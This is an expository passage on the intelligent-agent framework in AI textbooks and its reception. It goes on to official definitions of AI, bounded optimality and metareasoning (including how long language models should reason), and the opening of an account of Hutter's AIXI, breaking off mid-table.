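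The example makes the agent view attractive, but it doesn't turn vision into a branch of decision theory, because getting a reliable width from the image still takes optics, geometry and a great deal of learning. The framework gave vision and robotics a place in the agent, but the book still needed specialists to write about them. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher, wrote most of the second edition's chapter on vision. Two roboticists wrote most of the robotics chapters, John Canny for the first edition and Sebastian Thrun for the second.

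### Four editions

The first edition, dated 1995, came out at the end of 1994 and ran to 932 pages. According to the publisher's summary of Russell and Norvig, the problem of AI is to describe and build agents that receive percepts and perform actions. The summary presents production systems (collections of if-then rules), reactive agents, logical planners and decision-theoretic systems as different ways to represent the function from percepts to actions.

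The second edition, in 2003, acknowledged that AI had drawn on control theory, game theory, economics and neuroscience. It added sections on game theory and on mechanism design, which means setting the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. The third, dated 2009 or 2010 depending on the source, put more emphasis on environments that the agent can only partly observe or predict. Both prefaces call the intelligent agent the book's "main unifying theme".

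In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig generalised their definition of AI systems so that an agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. They also brought in Ian Goodfellow to help with a new chapter on deep learning, and Jacob Devlin and Ming-Wei Chang to help with one on deep learning for language. In the international version, the chapter on agents is about 27 pages long and the two on deep learning are about 64 in total. Page counts are a crude measure, since an idea that organises a book needn't take up much of it. But the new chapters are mostly about how to train networks, and a reader could follow them without the chapter on agents.

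More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the book's first edition, according to the preface of the second, and the third edition's preface mentions more than 1,000 schools. MIRI (2013), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put the figure at 1,200 universities and reported that the book was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. By 2026, the figure was over 1,500 universities in 135 countries. A very large number of students have therefore been assigned a textbook that contains the agent idea. That doesn't mean the idea organised their courses, because an instructor can assign the book and skip the theme.

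### What the reviewers thought

Martha Pollack, who taught AI at the University of Pittsburgh, had taught from preprints of the book for two years before reviewing it in 1995. She thought it was terrific, and praised its coverage, clear writing and uniform way of setting out algorithms. But she thought these merits had little to do with agents, and spent little time on the theme in her lectures.

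Part of the reason was practical, since even half the book filled a semester. Pollack also objected to the theme itself. The connection with agents seemed forced in game playing, and beside the point for much of the material on search, because search algorithms are important outside agents too. Elsewhere the connection was too obvious to be worth class time, although Pollack suspected that many students were glad to see it spelled out.

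Pollack's review is the most informative of the early ones because it reports what happened when someone taught the book without its agent theme. Pollack, who had done research on planning and on computational models of rationality, was hardly hostile to the idea. The objection about search is strong, because a program that finds the shortest route works the same way whether it is steering a taxi or laying out a circuit board. But the framework does help in deciding what to do when the route turns out to be blocked, which the algorithm leaves open.

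Other reviewers liked the theme more. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, called the chapter on agents "brilliant" because it explained why people had built the algorithms they did. Subramanian wrote that most newcomers want to know this first, and that the book presented AI as a set of related design principles instead of a "grab bag of tricks". Subramanian knew the material well from teaching it, but was also Russell's co-author on *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and so was likely to favor the approach.

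Gerd Brewka, of the Technical University of Vienna, had no such connection and was almost as enthusiastic. He thought the pieces of AI fitted together very nicely as parts of agent design, which gave beginners some orientation and gave researchers the feeling that their work mattered outside their own small community. He said the book might become the AI bible of the next decade.

Brewka's main complaint was about nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion that it may later have to withdraw. For example, it concludes from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety can fly, then withdraws this on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The first edition gave this subject about a page and, in Brewka's summary, treated it as interesting in theory and irrelevant in practice. Brewka worked in this area and had an obvious interest in seeing more of it, but he identified a real drawback of unification.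 An agent that uses probabilities can handle Tweety by lowering the probability that it flies, so a separate logic for such cases seems less necessary in a book about agents than it did to the people developing such logics. The fourth edition has a section of several pages on reasoning with default information.

Nilsson (1996), in *Stuart J. Russell, Peter Norvig*, reviewed the book over twelve pages of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, he published a textbook that also used agents as its unifying idea.

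### Other ways to write the textbook

Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998) starts with agents that only respond to stimuli and gradually gives them more abilities, until they can plan, reason and communicate. Kumar points out that this puts topics in unexpected places. Neural networks come up in the third chapter, because a simple network is one way to connect stimuli with responses, and learning appears throughout the book instead of having its own part.

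The agent theme matters more to the structure of Nilsson's book than to that of Russell and Norvig's. Pollack could drop the theme from Russell and Norvig's book and still teach search, logic and planning in the order they appear there, but the order of Nilsson's chapters makes little sense without it. Nilsson also wrote a short book for a fifteen-week course, so he could leave topics out more easily than Russell and Norvig, who set out to cover the whole field.

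David Poole and Alan Mackworth define AI as the study of intelligent computational agents. In the preface to the third edition of their textbook, they say they chose not to present "disconnected topics that do not fit together". They arrange the rest as a single space of possible designs with ten dimensions of complexity. An agent may, for example, be certain or uncertain about its world, act alone or among others, and have simple goals or complex preferences. Four examples recur throughout the book: a delivery robot, a diagnostic assistant, a tutoring agent and a trading agent. Poole and Mackworth treat logic and probability as choices within this space rather than as rival schools.

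Poole and Mackworth's book is probably the tidiest of the agent textbooks, partly because it covers only selected topics. They warn that it isn't a survey of AI research. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to build the agent they want students to imagine, one that handles all ten kinds of complexity at once.

George Luger's textbook offers a different kind of unity. *Welcome to the Fourth Edition!*, its preface, repeats the aim of earlier editions to unify the branches of AI through their theoretical foundations. For Luger, these are representation (how a program describes a problem) and search (how it explores possible solutions). This edition treats agents as an increasingly important approach, but only one among several. Luger writes that intelligence is "too complex to be described by any single theory" and that researchers are instead building a hierarchy of theories, with neural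 networks and genetic algorithms at the bottom, logical inference above them, and expert systems, agents and language understanding higher still.

Luger and the agent textbooks disagree less than this suggests. Russell and Norvig define an agent by its behaviour, which is compatible with a hierarchy of theories about what goes on inside it. The main difference is what students should learn first. Kumar describes a straw poll of about 80 AI instructors that provides some evidence on this. Instructors preparing students for jobs in industry and those at other universities gave different lists of core topics. Both lists included knowledge representation and search, which are Luger's two foundations, but otherwise they overlapped only on learning, which one list limited to neural networks. Neither list included agents, although Russell and Norvig's book had come out three years earlier. The poll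 was informal, and it asked about topics, so instructors who thought of agents as a theme may have had no reason to mention them.

### Official definitions of AI

The agent idea had more obvious success among people who needed a definition of AI for policy. In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked a group of experts to describe what an AI system is. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) acknowledges that the experts based their description on the view of AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The description then informed the OECD's formal recommendation on AI in 2019.

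In their account, a system has sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that connects them. Given objectives that people define, it makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. One example is a credit-scoring program, which takes in data about people's loans and repayments and acts by producing a score that affects who gets a loan. People can also serve as the sensors and actuators.

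The OECD thus kept the idea of an agent but did not require it to be rational. A system does not have to choose the best action to count as AI, so a bad credit-scoring program still qualifies. This is a sensible choice for a regulator, because regulators are often most interested in systems that work badly.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI also kept rationality. AI HLEG's *A definition of AI* (2018) states that "An AI system is thus first and foremost rational" and credits this to one of the most used AI textbooks, citing the third edition of Russell and Norvig in a footnote. The group explains that intelligence is a vague concept and that AI researchers mostly use rationality instead. Its main example is a machine that photographs a floor, decides whether it is dirty and, if so, starts a vacuum cleaner. The revised version, AI HLEG's *A Definition of AI* (2019), keeps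 the sentence about the textbook.

Besides the textbook, the group drew on an earlier definition by the European Commission, which was its starting point and already described systems that analyse their environment and take actions to achieve specific goals. The group added that a system decides "the best action(s)" for its goal. It described rational systems as a basic kind of AI that doesn't adapt its behaviour, with learning as an extra, whereas in Russell and Norvig's textbook a rational agent should learn as much as it can from what it perceives.

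The Norwegian government's *What is AI?*, part of its national AI strategy, starts from the European group's definition and keeps the phrase about the best action. The European Commission's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which sought a definition suitable for measuring AI activity, does the same.

The broad definition has since caused a small problem of terminology, because if every AI system senses and acts in pursuit of objectives, it is hard to say what is special about the products that companies now sell as "AI agents". The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) addresses this by collecting the features most common in definitions of AI agents and relating them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system.

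### Did it unify the field?

In a November 2026 interview with *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell recalled that the textbook's first edition set up the framework of the intelligent agent and then showed how all the earlier work in AI fitted into it. Some of that work described only part of an agent, and some described a whole agent but in a restricted environment and under strong assumptions. Russell considered this approach very useful at the time, but faulted it for assuming that someone could supply an adequate performance measure.

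This claim is more modest than the one in the first edition's cover blurb, and the evidence supports it. The framework let people compare methods that had developed separately. Seemingly unrelated systems, such as a route finder, a medical network and a robot that avoids walls, can all be described by what they can perceive, what they can do and how their designers score them. These descriptions also help predict where a method will fail, such as when a route finder meets a closed road. Brewka and Subramanian both valued the book for this, and it is presumably what the OECD's experts needed.

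The textbook did not unify the field in the sense of deriving its methods from common principles, as physicists derive the orbits of planets and the paths of cannonballs from the same laws. A designer can use expected utility to define what a vision system is for, but not to work out how to recognise a face, prove a theorem or train a network. Researchers continued to work on these problems in separate communities with their own methods. Pollack could teach the techniques without the agent theme because they had never depended on it.

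Russell's plans for a hypothetical fifth edition fit this reading. He told ERR that the 2020 edition already explained the basic technology of large language models, and that an update would mainly add their growth in size and data, the further training that makes them helpful, and their ability to reason before answering. He granted that readers might ask why they need all the other chapters. He answered that some researchers kept studying neural networks during the expert systems boom of the mid-1980s, and that without them there would be no large language models today. This is a good argument for a broad textbook, but it doesn't depend on the book having a unifying theme.

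## What does rationality mean when computing time is limited?

The vacuum robot could find its best action with one line of arithmetic. Most agents face longer calculations, and their circumstances usually change before they can finish. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites Herbert Simon's estimate that a program would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to find the best chess move by exact calculation.

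Leonard Savage, whose version of decision theory most AI researchers adopted, saw that the problem came from the theory as well as from slow machines. Suppose a person is offered a bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows logically from what they already know, so the theory requires them to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost. He suspected that doing so would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

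Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist in non-trivial environments. They compare four standards that a theory of AI might use instead of the vague word "rational", and reject all but one.

### Four standards

Perfect rationality requires an agent to maximise its expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far, even while it is still thinking. A perfectly rational chess player therefore has to find the best moves without ever losing on time. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces every action when it is due. Computability is a much weaker condition, requiring only that a program produce the action eventually. The best move in chess is computable, but no real computer can find it before its clock runs out.

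A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started thinking, however long that takes. Many of the systems that AI researchers built from logic or influence diagrams have this property. It shows that they could do the right thing in principle, but it guarantees very little in practice. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. With a three-minute limit, it would reply after more than 10⁴⁴ years. Researchers usually hoped to start from a calculatively rational program and speed it up. Russell and Subramanian doubt that this is a good place to start, though they admit that they can't prove it.

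Metalevel rationality applies to the thinking itself. The agent picks the best computations to perform as well as the best action. Russell and Eric Wefald gave a formula for this, the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, state in a form equivalent to

value of computing = expected utility of the best action afterwards − expected utility of the best action now − cost of computing.

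When the vacuum robot had a 0.3 chance of finding dirt in square B, its best plan was to go and look, which was worth 1.7. If it could first search its records and work out for certain whether B is dirty, it would go and clean three times in ten, for a net gain of 8, and otherwise stay put. That is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the search is worthwhile if doing it lowers utility by less than 0.7.

But the robot needs to know about the 0.7 before it searches, and working that out takes time too. In chess, choosing the ideal set of positions to examine can be harder than choosing the move. Rough rules help, such as a limit on how far ahead the program looks, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are the best ones. Later researchers eased the problem by doing the work in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a decision process of its own, in which each computation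 carries a penalty and the agent receives its reward when it stops and acts. The agent learns a policy for that process, so it doesn't have to solve it afresh for every decision.

Bounded optimality is the standard that Russell and Subramanian accept. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Formally, the program is

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that M can run.

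Here M is the machine and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program, including the effects of delays. Because the set of programs is finite, at least one must be best, so the standard can always be met. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. One or more of them would score best in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

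### Why judge programs instead of actions?

Designers control programs, which produce actions and computations. A standard of rationality that applies directly to actions or computations may therefore demand something no program can deliver.

Judging one decision at a time is also a problem. Suppose a chess program saves time by ignoring queen sacrifices, and misses a winning one. On that move, another sequence of computations would have done better, so a metalevel rational agent would have performed it. The shortcut makes sense only as a general policy, because it saves time in all the positions where such a sacrifice loses.

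Limits can also change what it is rational to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. This limits memory instead of speed, but the result again comes from comparing programs.

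### Sorting the mail

To show that bounded optimality was more than a definition, Russell and Subramanian applied it to a simple machine that sorts letters. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the last one, it jams. The time available for each letter is random, but the machine gets a signal when the next one is due.

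The machine has a stock of recognition procedures, and a program is a list of them to run in order. When the signal comes, the machine acts on the result of the best procedure that has finished. If the deadline were known in advance, the best program would be the single most accurate procedure that fits. If there were no deadline but each second lowered the score by a fixed amount, the best program would be the single procedure with the highest quality after that deduction. When the deadline is random, it is worth running a quick procedure first so that an answer is ready if the signal comes early.

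Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three in that order, the first finishes at 2 seconds, the second at 7 and the third too late to matter. The value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

With these numbers, running the quick procedure first adds nothing, because the 5-second one alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it first would raise the total to 0.30, more than any single procedure could achieve.

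For the mail sorter, they simulated 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises with time as 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), so a one-second network reads 59% of postcodes correctly and a five-second network 99%. They also included a procedure that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best overall at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better. The sequence needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

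The gain is modest and depends on an assumed accuracy curve. The sequence is also optimal only among lists of the given networks, for a machine that can run only such lists. Another program might do better on the same chip.

### A faster machine as a margin of error

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with running times, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian borrow this idea. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

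V\*(*l*, *k*M, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l*′, M, *n*) for every program *l*′.

V\* is the program's worst result in any environment of complexity *n*, and *k*M is the same machine made *k* times faster (or given *k* times the memory). The program may do worse than another on equal hardware, but increasing its speed by a fixed factor is enough for it to do at least as well. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of this one.

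The looser definition allows a program that can handle deadlines its designer didn't foresee. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Of the three procedures above, none finishes within 1 second, the 2-second procedure is the best choice for both 2 and 4, and the 7-second procedure is the best choice for 8. On a machine four times as fast, these runs take 2.75 seconds in total. The general program then has an answer of quality 0.7, while the tailor-made sequence on the original machine is still running its second procedure. At every moment, the general program's answer is at least as good as the tailor-made sequence's.

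A factor of four is a reasonable price for not having to know the deadline. The definition itself sets no limit on *k*, however, and a program that needs a machine a billion times faster would also qualify. (Computable versions of AIXI raise the same worry.)

### Simon, Good and the cost of thinking

Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s while criticising economists who assumed that people could calculate their best option. He proposed satisficing, which means considering the options in turn and taking the first that reaches a preset aspiration level. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of a person who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, the person takes it without looking at the other five.

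Satisficing takes little computation, but it provides no rule for how high to set the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how people and firms behave, but complain that it never became a general theory of how to design an agent. Later work narrowed the gap. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. Russell and Subramanian's own general-purpose program also needs an aspiration level if it receives no signal to stop.

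In 1971 I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian read this as metalevel rationality, which has the flaw already described. They concede that Good may have had the design of whole agents in mind, which would bring his idea closer to bounded optimality. The two are the same for an agent that will only ever make one decision in one situation. Eric Horvitz was using the term "bounded optimality" by 1987. In 2016 Russell still argued that it was closer than earlier candidates to what people informally mean by intelligence.

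Psychologists then took the idea back from AI. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher assumes that the mind has certain basic operations, each using some amount of time or other resources, and derives the heuristic with the highest expected utility after accounting for that use. The researcher compares the prediction with how people behave and, if it is wrong, revises the assumptions and tries again. In experiments where people judged whether more dots were moving left or right and earned points for correct answers, they gathered more evidence before answering than they would have under the bounded-optimal rule. This result is surprising because psychologists often say that people decide too quickly.

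Being able to revise the assumed costs is convenient, but it is also a weakness, because almost any behaviour looks optimal under some set of costs. Lieder and Griffiths offer the approach as a method for building models, not as a finished theory or a new standard for judging people, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Who finds the best program?

One objection to bounded optimality is that it replaces one hard problem with another. If finding the best move is too hard, searching through 2 to the power of 67 million programs for the best chess player looks hopeless.

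The usual answer is that the designer can do the searching instead of the agent. A designer can spend a year on a program that must decide in seconds, and that year's work can serve millions of decisions. Sometimes the search is also easier than it looks. The mail sorter's 40 networks can form about a trillion lists even if each list must be in order of quality, but Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps. They acknowledge that these are very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger range of programs.

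Lieder and Griffiths propose that in people, evolution, childhood development and learning do the designer's job. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues object that this moves the intractable problem to evolution without solving it. A rival theory, that people choose from a toolbox of simple heuristics suited to their surroundings, has the same problem. According to *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), cognitive scientists in Nijmegen proved that adapting the toolbox to an environment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

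This objection is strong against the claim that human minds are optimal, but weaker against bounded optimality as a standard. An engineer can test two programs on the same machine and keep the better one without knowing the best possible program, and evolution can likewise improve a mind without perfecting it. Lieder and Griffiths accept part of the criticism. They write that the processes that adapt the mind are also limited, so we should not expect its heuristics to be perfect.

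The dependence on an assumed set of tasks is harder to remove. In the three-procedure example, running the 2-second and 5-second procedures in order scores exactly as much as running the 5-second one alone, so both programs are optimal under the definition. Now suppose the designer was wrong, and deadlines always fall within 4 seconds. The 5-second procedure alone never finishes and scores nothing, while the sequence still scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The definition provides no basis for choosing the sequence, though most engineers would have preferred it from the start.

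The asymptotic version helps a little because it can use the worst case instead of an average, and its general-purpose program handles any deadline, but someone must still specify the class of environments. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic relative to the information about the environment gained through experience and evolution. This is more realistic, but it makes the standard depend on the quality of that information. Any agent that plans under uncertainty must make assumptions about its environment. With bounded optimality, the designer makes them, and a program with no spare capacity to learn may be unable to revise them.

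### How long should a language model reason?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Every token (a word or part of a word) it writes takes computing time, so its developers face Good's problem on every query. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a model derived the right answer within 500 tokens and then produced another 452. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found the same behavior across many models and tests, especially in mathematics.

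Much of the recent research on this problem borrows from metalevel rationality. De Sabbata and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2025, use the value of computation most directly. They score a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log probability of the model giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model generates four chains for each question, and the researchers train it on those that score above average. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 146 tokens per output with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9% under a standard method that rewards only correct answers.

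The researchers use the formula to select a better program in advance. This resembles bounded optimality, although they don't show that the result is the best program the hardware could run. The trained model can't calculate the value of a computation itself, because the score requires the correct answer.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, describe overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning. They leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small second model to control it. At paragraph breaks, this controller makes the reasoner continue, be brief, skip steps or stop. With a seven-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy rose by 4.7 points and the reasoning became 53% shorter. With a larger reasoner that was not used in the controller's training, the reasoning was 46% shorter but average accuracy on four tests barely changed, at 62.1% against 62.3%.

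The training reward departs from the theory in two ways. It counts only the reasoner's tokens and ignores the controller's own computation, which is what makes metalevel rationality unattainable. It also penalises every wrong answer equally, however long the reasoning took. A model guided by the value of computation would give up early on a problem it can't solve, but this reward gives it no reason to.

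Reasoning models seem to be bad at giving up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people and models on the same puzzles. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while the reverse was true of people. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam and a visible point value for each question. A good strategy would be to start with questions that need few tokens and are worth many points. The models mostly worked in the order of presentation and used fewer tokens on later questions, and the point values made almost no difference. In the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash used no tokens on 69% of the questions. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not favour questions worth more points.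 Five of the seven were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach a model to predict how much computation a problem will need and whether it is worth attempting.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) are more optimistic. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, they argue that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving effort. Their models had to work out which two variables in a list determined an outcome. With short lists, the models tested the pairs one at a time. With longer lists, they tended to use each observation to rule out many pairs at once, except where the logic of the problem made this inefficient. The shift is sensible, but the researchers never measured how much computation each strategy required. They inferred that the strategies were economical because the models chose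 them, so the evidence is weaker than that from the exams, where the budget and the points were explicit.

Language models also break the original theory's assumption that computing, apart from the time it takes, can't make an agent worse off because the agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so it can't easily ignore a bad argument it has just written, and Wen and colleagues note that long deliberation can lead a model away from a correct solution. Extra computation can still help when a system manages it well. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) made the choice of what to compute next an explicit part of an agent, which improved results in every matched comparison at its main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three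 frontier models.

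## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it optimal?

Bounded optimality accounts for a machine's limits, but requires someone to specify the environments the machine will face and how likely each one is. Marcus Hutter wanted to remove that requirement, even if that meant ignoring the machine's limits. His agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power, and its design assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment.

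In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild. A chess program has the rules, so a fast enough computer can check every line of play. Nobody has written down the rules for what happens on a city street, so a computer has nothing definite to search.

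Hutter first described the agent in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which gives predictions when they are unknown. Hutter wrote Solomonoff's probabilities with the Greek letter ξ (xi) and called the agent AIξ, which later became AIXI. He published a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. The textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a gentler account for late undergraduates and also covers the two decades of work in between.

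### Environments as programs

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player might get 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 on all other moves.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each cycle the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is a guess of 0, 1 or 2, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head has probability 1/2, and no heads and two heads have probability 1/4 each, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

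Hutter models the environment as a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The agent sees the percepts but not the program's code or working memory. The model also covers chance events such as coin tosses. A program can't predict their results, but it can compute their probabilities, which is all the theory requires.

AIXI's only assumption about its world is that some program can do this, and by the standards of AI that assumption is mild. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that most work in reinforcement learning assumes much more, for instance that the rules of the environment never change. Legg and Hutter argue that dropping AIXI's assumption would achieve little, because most of the additional environments would have no structure for an agent to learn.

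### Preferring short programs

However long AIXI has been running, many different programs will fit everything it has seen. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a puzzle from intelligence tests, which asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula

2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. The data can't settle the matter, so anyone who prefers 10 must be relying on something else.

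In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) traces Solomonoff's answer back to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. For example, the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 could be the first digits of π or of the fraction 355/113. Both continue with a 2, and they first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 for π and 9 for the fraction. Until the eighth digit appears, a sensible reasoner keeps both theories and gives more weight to the simpler one. This requires a measure of simplicity.

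The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. For a typical random string, the program has to contain more or less the whole string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

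The measure depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of an interpreter for the first. A 500-bit interpreter hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a 3-bit program should count for more than a 5-bit one.

Solomonoff turned program length into probability. Imagine feeding a computer random bits by tossing a fair coin for each one. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the probability. The probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with it, which is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that print it. The shortest programs contribute most, but all of them count. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.)

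Hutter applied the same weighting to environments, which gives a universal prior. An environment with a 3-bit program starts with a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program starts with 1/1,024. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many programs.

AIXI then learns by Bayes's rule, the same calculation that gave the vacuum robot its probability of dirt after a signal from the sensor:

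P(*q* | history) = P(*q*) × P(history | *q*) / P(history).

Here *q* is a program, and P(history) is the sum of P(*q*) × P(history | *q*) over all programs. If a program involves no chance, P(history | *q*) is 1 when the program would have printed this history and 0 otherwise, so learning means eliminating the programs that don't match the history. Suppose there were only three programs, with 3, 5 and 6 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. The 5-bit program starts with a probability of 2/11. If a percept contradicts the 3-bit program, the other two keep their ratio of two to one, and the probability of the 5-bit program rises to 2/3.

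In theory, this works extremely well for prediction. Catt sets out Solomonoff's main theorem, which applies to any sequence of bits from a source whose probabilities a program can compute. If the source has complexity *K*, the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most *K* × ln 2 / 2, however long the sequence is. For a source whose complexity is 100 bits, the limit is about 35. The predicted probability can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average, even in an infinite sequence.

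### An example with two levers

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. An agent's actions affect what happens next and also what it finds out, so it has to plan.

Suppose a machine has two levers, and only two programs could describe it, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right lever gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For a single pull, the left lever is better because its expected reward is 0.5, while the right lever's is only 0.2.

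Now let the agent have *m* pulls. If it always pulls left, it earns 0.5*m*. If it tries the right lever first, that one pull reveals which program is running. With probability 0.8 it earns nothing on the first pull and goes back to the left lever for the other *m* − 1. With probability 0.2 it earns 1 on every pull. The expected total is

0.8 × 0.5(*m* − 1) + 0.2*m* = 0.6*m* − 0.4.

This is more than 0.5*m* once *m* exceeds 4. With ten pulls, trying the right lever gives an expected total of 5.6, and ignoring it gives 5. With four pulls, both policies give 2, and with fewer, the agent should stay on the left lever. If the test is worth doing, the agent should do it immediately, because each pull of the left lever beforehand lowers the expected total by 0.1.

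AIXI explores without the bonus that designers of reinforcement learning systems often add to reward a system for seeing something new. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores because useful information leads to higher reward later, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough. The vacuum robot that checked for dirt before cleaning did so for the same reason.

How willing the agent is to explore depends on the prior. If the program under which the right lever pays is *k* bits longer than its rival, testing that lever is worthwhile only when *m* exceeds 2ᵏ. In the example, *k* is 2, so the threshold is 4. If *k* were 10, the agent would try the right lever only if it had more than 1,024 pulls left.

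The calculation also assumes that the agent can respond to what it sees. If it had to fix the whole sequence of pulls in advance, each pull of the right lever would be worth 0.2 and it would never choose one. A planner therefore has to alternate between averaging over the percepts that might follow each action and choosing the best next action for each percept, until the last cycle. A chess program alternates similarly between its own best move and its opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over the possible replies instead of assuming the worst one.

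### Hutter's equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this into one line. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The round brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each of them ranges over.

| Symbol | Meaning |
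|---|---|
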